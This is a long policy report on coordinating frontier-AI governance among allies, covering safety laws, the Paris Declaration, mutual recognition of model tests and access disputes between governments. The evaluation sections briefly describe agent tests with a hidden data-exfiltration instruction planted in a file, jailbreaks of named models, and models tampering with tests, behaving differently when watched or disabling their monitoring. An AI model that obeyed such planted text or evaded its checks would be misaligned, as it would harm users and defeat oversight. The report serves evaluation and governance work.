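A joint project could also fall outside much of this law. A new organisation funded by government contributions might have no revenue in the ordinary sense. Under California's law, a developer with revenue below $500 million needs neither a framework nor a summary of internal risks, and is exempt from the fines. The law also excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The EU AI Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The more closely a coalition effort resembled a weapons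 programme, such as the F-35 project that Belfield uses as a model, the less of today's AI safety law would apply to it. Its members would have to write equivalent duties into their own agreement.

Employees face a similar gap. California's law protects certain safety staff who tell the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or the responsible people inside their company about a danger. Foreign governments aren't on that list, so an engineer who took her concerns to an allied AI institute could not rely on this protection.

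### Why the rules differ

The location of the companies is probably part of the explanation. The EU has few frontier developers of its own, and its main leverage over American ones is access to its market, so release is the natural point for it to regulate. The United States could regulate any stage of development, but it has the most to lose if rules slow its companies down. The June order attributes American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

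A better argument against binding limits is that nobody knows how to write them. Laws use computing power as a trigger because officials can detect and count it, and because larger training runs tend to produce more capable models. But that relationship is empirical and could change, and better algorithms reduce the computation needed for the same capability each year. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal to revise the thresholds every couple of months, which no legislature could manage. Tests of the models themselves cannot yet measure risk well enough to replace the thresholds in law. Small changes in a question's wording can alter the result considerably, and the UK AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

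Legislators have been sensitive to this kind of objection. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original bill, she wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine reports. The amendments that followed cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts for a new framework before signing the present law, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

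Industry also objects to having many rulebooks. At a December 2026 panel, Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued that inconsistent state rules cost small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The complaint is fair for AI law in general but has less force here, because the California and New York laws mostly match and reserve their main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the group's own economist assumed would follow.

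Supporters of binding rules can cite the racing models, in which a company that takes a costly precaution alone may lose business to one that doesn't, while a shared requirement puts the same cost on both. They can also cite California's legislature, which found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some reported too little and too inconsistently. Even the signatories of the White House Accord agreed that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

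The weakness of the tests can also be an argument for regulation. Some of the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would put the burden of proof on developers, as a safety case does, so no one would have to define a dangerous result in advance. But this could block a harmless model for a long time, since no available test could show that it was safe. A coalition that feared a rival would find that delay hard to tolerate.

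The current US administration has opposed even light state requirements on AI developers. A Utah bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, much as California does. In February 2026 the White House called the bill "unfixable", and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The administration has instead asked Congress for a single, "minimally burdensome" national standard.

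Congress may set stricter requirements. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, originally barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would let more protective state laws stand. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and she may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. These duties would apply to work inside the company, before any release.

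## Turning different national rules into a common standard

Allies could share a safety standard without passing the same law. They could adopt an identical rule, set a minimum that any member may exceed, accept one another's tests and approvals, or write technical standards that their separate laws can cite.

### Four methods

Suppose a developer's home state requires safety tests only before a model's release, while another member wants them before the company's own staff use it. Under an identical rule, the two states would have to agree on when to test, which tests to use and which models to cover, leaving each state responsible only for enforcement. A developer could then gain nothing by moving. But agreement would be hard to reach, because the treaty proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues set thresholds for regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and experts disagree about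 whether to count compute used after pre-training. Members might settle for whatever the most reluctant of them would accept, then have to renegotiate when training methods changed.

With a minimum standard, members need to agree only on the least that each will require, so the stricter state can keep its earlier test. But the minimum may be too low to change anyone's behaviour, and a state that goes well above it puts its own developers at a disadvantage in the race.

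Mutual recognition lets each state keep its own law and treat another's test or approval as its own. The members have to agree that their tests and approvals are equivalent and trust whoever did the work. A developer then doesn't have to repeat the same test in nine countries, and a small state that can't find testers can rely on another member's results. The weakness is that a careless approval by one member is valid in all the others.

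Technical standards specify methods, such as how to log a model's actions or how many attempts to give it in a test. Each legislature still decides who must comply, what result is acceptable and what the penalty is. Under the EU AI Act, which takes this approach, a company that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the matching legal duty. But standards take a long time to write, and the European committees missed their original 2025 deadline. Companies also employ many of the experts who could sit on such committees. Even a perfect standard would not settle the hardest question, which is what result is acceptable. Two governments could measure the same 5% failure rate and only one of them might approve the model.

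### Mutual recognition, step by step

Before a British institute could accept an American tester's report on a new model instead of repeating the work, the coalition's members would have to accredit testers, which means deciding whose reports count. They would consider the testers' skills, their access to the model, how well they protect its weights and who pays them. They would also decide whether the developer's own staff may do some of the testing. Laboratories in other industries can show their competence under an international standard, ISO/IEC 17025, but it covers how a laboratory works, not which tests reveal that a model is evading its controls.

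Next, both institutes test the same models for a trial period and compare results. Their results may differ simply because they run the tests differently. If a model has a 10% chance of completing a dangerous task on each independent attempt, an institute that allows one attempt will report 10%, while one that allows ten and counts any success will report 65%. The institutes also need to agree on what a score implies. Scholefield and colleagues cite researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model can answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice make a weapon.

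Members can accept certificates only after that. Current tests can't show that a model is safe, so a certificate could accurately state only that a named tester ran certain tests and got certain results. It would also have to identify the exact model version and use it covers.

After that, joint audits check that members are keeping to the arrangement. Inspectors from one member observe another's tests, read the records and repeat a sample of the work. Each member also needs the right to suspend recognition at short notice, without first proving that its ally was wrong.

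### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation already uses a version of this system. Under an agreement between the United States and the European Union that took effect in 2011, the regulator in the manufacturer's home country does the main examination of a new aircraft. The other regulator checks selected features, relies on the first for much of the rest, and then issues its own certificate.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) followed on 27 March. The FAA had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees authorised to act for it, so EASA, in relying partly on the FAA, was also relying on Boeing. Boeing was in a hurry because Airbus was already selling a more efficient rival.

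The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight that crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. EASA suspended flights of the MAX in Europe on 12 March. That day the FAA still saw no basis for grounding the aircraft, but it grounded it on 13 March.

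EASA then withdrew much of its reliance on the FAA. In April 2019 it set conditions for the aircraft's return, including that it would approve Boeing's design changes itself and review the design more widely. Its pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020. The FAA cleared the MAX on 18 November 2020, but EASA waited until 27 January 2021 and added requirements, including a temporary ban on using the autopilot for certain high-precision approaches. Patrick Ky, then EASA's director, said the agency would review American projects more independently in future.

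Something like a joint audit also took place, but only after the crashes, when the FAA invited NASA and nine foreign regulators to examine how it had certified the aircraft. They reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently.

EASA used its right to suspend the Boeing 737 MAX within two days of the second crash. The suspension was effective because EASA had its own engineers and test pilots, and because Boeing could not ignore the European market. A coalition member that had given up its own testers to save money could still refuse a certificate, but it would struggle to identify the fault or tell when it had been fixed.

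An AI coalition would have two further difficulties. First, grounding an aircraft in Europe protects the people who would have flown in it there, but suspending an American model's certificate would leave the model running inside the American company, where an accident could still affect everyone. Second, EASA acted on two indisputable crashes, whereas the evidence against a model might be a few odd entries in a log.

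### The Paris Declaration

The Paris Declaration, also called the Paris Call, is the broadest recent attempt at a common standard for frontier AI. It came out of a meeting hosted by President Macron on 9 November 2026, and its full text appears in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration has three main commitments.

The first is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by shared technical standards and tools. It covers misuse as well as misalignment and loss of control. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository.

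The second is about responsibility. All signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise fail-safe mechanisms to shut models down, "including during training and internal use", and a governance structure with independent oversight. Policy makers recognise the need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.

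Under the third, governments, researchers and developers commit to sharing information, reporting incidents and building early warning systems. They will explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. Policy makers also commit to offering whistleblowers confidential channels.

The official lists of signatories differ. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. All three took part in the meeting, according to the French statement reported in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), so the Dutch ministry may have counted participants as signatories. It may also have included later endorsements, since the declaration remains open. Global News also lists Japan as an endorser.

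Nine companies are on both lists: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list adds Sakana AI and four civil society organisations (LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri).

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States did not sign the call, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Of the six companies that signed the White House Accord in September, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed in Paris. Canada and the Netherlands are the only signatories among the nine founding states in MacAskill's proposed joint project.

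The declaration is a political statement, so a signatory that ignores it breaks no law, and it creates no body to check compliance. The French presidency's communiqué set out no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Many of the promises are also qualified. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way consistent with existing practices. The promise of strict compliance refers to national standards, so companies in a country without such standards have little to comply with.

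The shutdown promise goes further than most current law because it covers training and internal use, but it only requires a company to have a shutdown switch. It does not specify what would justify using the switch or give any government the power to order its use.

The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its contents, but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". BetaKit also notes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments. The French presidency argues that the declaration brings together, for the first time, commitments from AI companies to a coordinated international response. That is a fair account of what is new, but it doesn't answer the criticism. The public repository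 is probably the most useful part, because it would let outsiders see which companies had published comparable results.

### Three narrower efforts

The United Kingdom and Canada renewed a partnership between their AI institutes on 13 October 2026. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will work on interoperable standards "to enable recognition" of appropriate security practices and choose priorities for common international standards. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. These are early steps towards mutual recognition, but neither country has agreed to accept the other's approval of a model.

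Britain wants to take this work to the G20, which it will chair in 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's late-November release, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during the British presidency. The G20 has the reach that the Paris meeting lacked because it includes both the United States and China, but it also has more governments that could weaken the text.

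The G7's Hiroshima process is older and has produced a questionnaire that companies fill in. The G7 published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, launched the questionnaire based on it in February 2025. Companies describe how they identify risks, secure their models and govern themselves, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. They all answer the same questions, which makes the answers easier to compare, but participation is voluntary and the OECD does not audit the replies. The Paris signatories cited the Hiroshima process as groundwork for their own framework.

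Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a standards body of their own. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report by The Information that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. This certification could determine who is qualified to audit companies under the White House Accord. No launch had become public by early December.

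The companies based their plan on FINRA, the industry-run body that regulates American brokerage firms. But FINRA has legal backing. Most brokers who deal with the public must join, FINRA can fine or expel them, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Stan reports that nobody has yet set out the new body's enforcement powers. If a company could leave without losing anything, the body could do little to make it halt when halting would hurt the company most.

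### Whose rule would prevail

Critics of common standards often predict that they will sink to the level of the laxest member. Mutual recognition without a minimum standard makes this likely, because a developer with offices in several states can seek approval from the most lenient regulator and use the certificate everywhere. Consensus has a similar effect, since the most reluctant government can refuse to sign. New York's retreat to California's requirements also offers some support for the prediction.

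But the prediction is too sweeping. New York still has a frontier AI law, although many states have none. The European Union has kept its lower computing threshold, and the MAX crashes led both Europe and the US Congress to tighten aircraft certification. Members can also set a minimum standard for recognizing each other's rules. California's law, for example, lets a state office accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's own if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter.

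The opposite prediction is that the strictest large market sets the rule for everyone. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect, because many companies follow European rules worldwide. It occurs when a market is too valuable to leave and a product is expensive to make in separate versions. Frontier models partly meet these conditions, since a developer is unlikely to repeat a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars for one region. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the European code of practice in 2025.

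But a company can train one model and choose where to sell it. In 2024 Meta withheld its new multimodal Llama models from the European Union, blaming unpredictable regulation. It also declined to sign the European code. A developer that keeps a model for its own research has no European sales to lose.

Market power is therefore best suited to influencing the documents and tests that accompany a finished product. If members without their own frontier developers wanted a higher standard during training and internal use, they would have to offer or withhold something other than access to their customers, such as the equipment and components that the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply for AI chips.

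## Joint model testing by the allied AI institutes

Mutual recognition of tests works only if two laboratories can get the same result from the same model. Government AI institutes have worked on this since November 2024 through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of the nine founding countries in MacAskill's proposed joint project are members, and Germany and the Netherlands are represented through the EU.

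### What the members can do

The network's published aims are scientific and include no power to approve a model, demand access to one or stop a training run. Any such power comes from a member's own law, and most members have little. The European AI Office can enforce the AI Act, but the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) cannot legally compel a company to share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

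The American member, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also relies on voluntary agreements. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its remit. The centre concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". An allied request to halt an American model could easily count as such regulation.

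The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members changed the name after meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the United Kingdom became coordinator, a role that includes leading work on shared guidance. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as a response to the pace of AI development and links better measurement to public trust, and trust to adoption. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), published two months later, says the United States takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

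MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*, but neither government explained why the word had been dropped. The United States had already removed it from its own institute's name in June 2025, so the change probably made it easier for Washington to stay in the network. It also loosened the network's purpose, since an institute can measure a model's usefulness as easily as its danger.

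### Three exercises

The institutes have published three joint exercises, listed here by date of publication.

| Date | Models | Tests | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking | Singapore for all ten languages, with Australia and Japan repeating one each; United Kingdom for hacking |
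| July 2025 | Unnamed models | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking | Singapore for fraud and leaks, with variations by France and South Korea; United Kingdom, Australia and the EU for hacking |

The second exercise tested whether a model's safeguards hold across languages. Members translated 6,000 prompts, and an automated grader marked the answers. Human reviewers found mistakes in its marking, especially in languages such as Telugu and Farsi, for which less training data may exist. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns against treating the results as a sign that any model is safe to release.

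The third exercise was the largest and tested agents, which are systems in which a model plans a task and carries it out with software tools. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), gives average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other. The best result in any language was about 57%. Some categories in the earlier exercise, which used conversation instead of tools, had reached 99%, although the models and tasks were different.

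All ten members except the United States took part in the third exercise. The United States had helped lead the first and contributed input and analysis on the hacking tests in the second. Its absence is a serious gap for any coalition that wants to use this work, because most of the models that might need halting are American.

The other nine had unequal roles. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, coded what each institute did in all three exercises and found that those leading an exercise also ran the models. Kenya progressed from labelling answers to writing new fraud tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, ran tests that others had designed. Adan and colleagues leave open whether Kenya could have repeated the third exercise alone. In a coalition, a member in Kenya's position might have a vote on a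 halt without being able to check the test used to justify it.

### From a maths problem to a score

The maths test in the first exercise shows how a score is produced and where it can go wrong. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the exercise.

The three institutes chose GSM8K, a public set of school maths word problems. The test was already too easy for leading models, but that didn't matter because the purpose was to compare procedures. Each problem has one correct number, so there should be little disagreement about whether an answer is right.

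All three institutes showed the model eight solved problems before each new one and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight problems. Each team used its own settings, including a limit on answer length. A program found the final number in each answer and compared it with the correct one. The score was the percentage of exact matches.

Singapore's first score was 89.9%, against 94.8% for the United Kingdom and 96.4% for the United States. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the model's answers together and traced the gap to the length limits and the program that extracted the final number. A model that reasons at length can reach the limit before it states its answer, and the program can miss a number that appears in an unexpected place. In both cases, the model may have solved the problem but received no credit. After the corrections, Singapore's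 score rose to 96.2% without any change to the model.

The three teams got different scores on the reading test, and debugging could not close the gap. The test mixed questions that a passage answered with questions it didn't, to see whether the model would make something up. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions. The American team wrote more detailed ones, asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent time improving the prompt. On a scale that combines how exact and how complete the answers were, the model scored 73.3 in the British team's test, 77.5 in the Singaporean team's and 82.7 in the American team's.

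All three can be right, because they measure different things. The American figure is closer to what the model can do when someone works to get the best out of it, and the British one is closer to what it does when asked plainly. For a dangerous skill, the higher figure is usually more relevant, since a determined criminal would also work on the prompt. But suppose a coalition had agreed to halt any model that scored above 80 on a test of a dangerous skill, and the institutes got these three results. Only the American score would require a halt.

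### When the test includes tools and judges

Tests of agents have more places where results can diverge. The third exercise used simulated tools so that an agent could attempt fraud without harming anyone. One simulated code-sharing site did not support the real site's search commands, but agents kept using them. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that in the hacking tests, agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved another way, but the faults may have made the models look less capable than they were.

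Such failures can also lower a safety score. On the ambiguous but harmless tasks, an agent failed if it could not operate its tools, just as it did if it mishandled them dangerously. In the English-language tests, execution failed on roughly 30% of harmless tasks. A pass rate of 46% therefore partly measures competence, and a later model could score higher by handling tools better, without being more careful.

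Two other models judged the agent's behaviour, and humans labelled the same records. One judge disagreed with the humans on about 23% of cases on average and the other on about 28%, usually because the judge was more lenient. When a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, the human graders recognised a crime, but the judges classed the request as harmless. In other cases, the agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask for clarification. Some judges passed it because it hadn't finished the task, although the humans had failed it for starting.

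Human graders also differed among themselves. Some labelled unclear cases "not applicable", while others marked them as a pass or a fail. The exercise's formula keeps unclear cases in the total, and each language had 156 tasks, so a grader who passed ten borderline cases instead of setting them aside would raise the score by more than six percentage points. Chance adds a similar amount of uncertainty. If the tasks were a random sample, a 46% pass rate from a single run would have a margin of error of about eight points.

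Fixing every setting in advance would be of limited help, because the same change affects models differently. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's accuracy in the hacking tests and barely affected the other's. South Korea varied the temperature on a third model in the fraud and leak tests, with five runs at each setting, and found no significant difference.

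### What the institutes have agreed

In February 2026 the members published eight points of consensus in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they begin and report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work. They should choose between testing a model's best performance and its ordinary performance, the choice that separated the three reading scores. They should also check the quality of their results, report each evaluation separately, state headline findings in plain terms, give margins of uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures.

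Five questions stayed open:

- whether a test should rest on a risk model, meaning a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm
- what to prioritise when money, people and time are short
- how much to publish about methods that might help someone reproduce a dangerous capability
- how flexible a standard report template should be
- how to test a complete AI system instead of the model alone

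The first matters most for a halt, because allies who agree on a score may still disagree about the danger.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first detailed guidance, *Best Practice*, for independent evaluators who use existing automated tests. It builds on a draft by NIST, so the United States has influenced the common method despite missing the largest exercise. The central rule is that evaluators must score all models in a comparison the same way, but prompts need to match only if the purpose requires it. Evaluators may adjust a prompt to get the best from a model if they use different questions for the final score. They should keep full logs and record the exact model version, the settings and the company serving the model, since two providers can run the same model with different capabilities.

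Following this advice would probably have exposed the faults in the maths test early. It would not have settled which of the three reading scores to use, because a coalition would first have to decide whether to measure the model's best or typical performance.

Neither document covers loss of control or sets out tests for use during a training run. The July guidance leaves out tests of agents and tests of propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way), the two kinds most directly relevant to whether a model might escape its developer's control. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members will give particular attention to agents in their next guidance.

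The guidance directs evaluators to look for models that tamper with a test or act differently because they have noticed they are being tested, but it treats both behaviors as sources of measurement error. These behaviors may also be evidence of misalignment, which an official deciding whether to call a halt would want to know about.

### From a score to a halt

If three allied institutes tested an American model on the same hacking tasks, they could get comparable results. The institutes already share tests and software, and they have shown that they can find out why their results differ. Members could agree in advance that a certain score, under stated conditions, requires a halt. But the first exercise took up much of October and November 2024, for three simple tests of a model that anyone could download. If a model were still in training, the version tested might be out of date by the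 time the institutes agreed on the results.

Joint assessment of loss-of-control risk is much further off. Even if all three institutes found that a model could switch off its own monitoring in 40% of attempts, they would still need to judge how likely it was to do so unprompted and what level of risk was unacceptable. The network has no common method for either judgement.

The United States and the United Kingdom have also worked together outside the network. Before OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, their institutes ran what NIST called "separate but complementary tests" on the model. Dividing the work this way covers more risks in the same time, but it gives neither institute a check on the other's results.

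A halt might be based on a single log rather than a score. An authentic record of a model disabling its monitoring and hiding the fact could be more persuasive than any average, and the institutes' practice of reading transcripts together would help them examine it. But in the third exercise, people read identical records of an agent's behaviour, and some saw harm where others did not. Allies would need to agree on which acts justify a halt before they see a particular model's log.

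## Whether an allied institute can test a model built in another country

Agreed test methods don't help an institute that can't get access to the model. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked two American companies to withhold new models from British testers until US agencies had examined them. It had reportedly dropped the request by 12 October.

### What useful access consists of

An institute needs the model early enough for its findings to change what the developer does. UK AISI has sometimes had such early access. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. An institute that starts testing on launch day can still warn customers, but the developer's own staff may have used the model for months by then.

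What a tester can learn also depends on which version of the model it receives. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5, which one member of the House of Lords described as Mythos "with guardrails". Mythos is a related model, access to which is more restricted. A tester that received only Fable could measure how well the guardrails held, but would learn less about what the model could do if they failed.

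Testers also need time and computing power. When UK AISI ran an early version of Mythos through a simulated 32-step network attack in April, the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. If 30% is its true success rate, a tester with time for only one attempt would have a 70% chance of seeing it fail.

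Finally, the institute has to be free to report what it finds. UK AISI published its Mythos findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its American counterpart has stopped publishing its safety reports, and Congress began asking why in August, according to N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*. In a coalition, an institute would also need permission to share its findings with the other members, because their governments cannot demand a halt over a finding that only the developer hears.

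Outside the European Union, nearly all cross-border testing depends on the developer's consent, because the British and American institutes both work through voluntary agreements. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether UK AISI would get statutory powers, the minister answered that existing regulators are best placed to regulate most AI systems, at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

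An institute that tests a model by consent can have good access but no influence over the launch. In a debate on 16 June, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a member of the Lords said that UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos, including some that might yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The speaker wanted the institute to be able to delay or prevent a launch. The minister replied that the institute had tested both models and that the government had advised companies on their defences, but she did not offer it that power. Anthropic says that UK AISI, the US government and others tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and that nobody found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. Both accounts could be true, because a method that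 gets around a safeguard only narrowly can still be dangerous.

### The US order against foreign users

The strongest legal tool any government used in 2026 was the Commerce Department order of 12 June, which cut off foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

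Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. It considered the flaw minor because other public models could find the same software vulnerabilities without a jailbreak. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

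The order relied on export law. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, calls the Commerce Department's theory novel because it treats remote use of a model as an export. Under official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, remote access to cloud software was not an export, and a bill before Congress would give the department the power it assumed it had. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

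If the department's theory holds up, a British scientist who sends a test question from London to a model in California is receiving an export, and the US government can require a licence for it. American agencies still rely on voluntary agreements for their own tests, so the United States has claimed a firmer legal right to exclude foreign testers than to test the models itself.

### The dispute of September and October

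Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received it before launch, the first time this had happened with a major model, although comparable American organisations had. Anthropic gave no public reason. It said in its announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners.

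UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee. According to The Indian Express, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. De Zoete also said his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. These facts don't establish that Washington had told Anthropic to leave the British out.

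The evidence for that comes from unnamed sources. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until the US had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* describes Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Politico got no comment from Anthropic, Bloomberg got none from OpenAI, and neither outlet received a reply from the White House. The British government said only that UK AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies.

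The reversal is just as hard to document from the American side. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), The Telegraph reported it on 11 October, and neither President Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters' questions about it. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said in a speech that his government had been working with Washington "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He also confirmed that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

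Argon is weaker evidence of a reversal than it seems, because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. Narayan did not list all the other models, so his announcement does not show whether British testers had received Mythos 5.1. Ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely. NDTV Profit reports that when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". No agreement guaranteeing British access had become public by early December.

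### Who should test first

The senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. This concern is reasonable, because a model that finds unknown flaws in common software endangers anyone who has not yet fixed them, and each additional group with access includes people who might leak or misuse what they learn. The official's other, simpler reason was that these are American companies.

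Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. To a government with that view, a network of foreign institutes with early access could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

The security argument supports giving the United States a head start in testing a model for hacking, since American institutions such as hospitals may need time to repair their computers. It is less convincing as a reason to delay British tests of whether the model deceives its developers, because those tests don't require such repairs first. But both kinds of test use the same model, so the US government could reply that it cannot give access for one without risking access for the other.

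A short head start for US agencies might take little testing time from the allies. If a company finishes a model 30 days before its planned launch and US agencies take ten days, an allied institute that waits for them still has twenty. If they take the full 30 days that the June executive order allows, it starts on launch day. The official said the US-first policy applied to every new frontier model, and UK AISI still tested Astra before release, so the policy evidently doesn't always prevent allied testing before launch. But an allied institute cannot plan on this while Washington keeps its review rules private.

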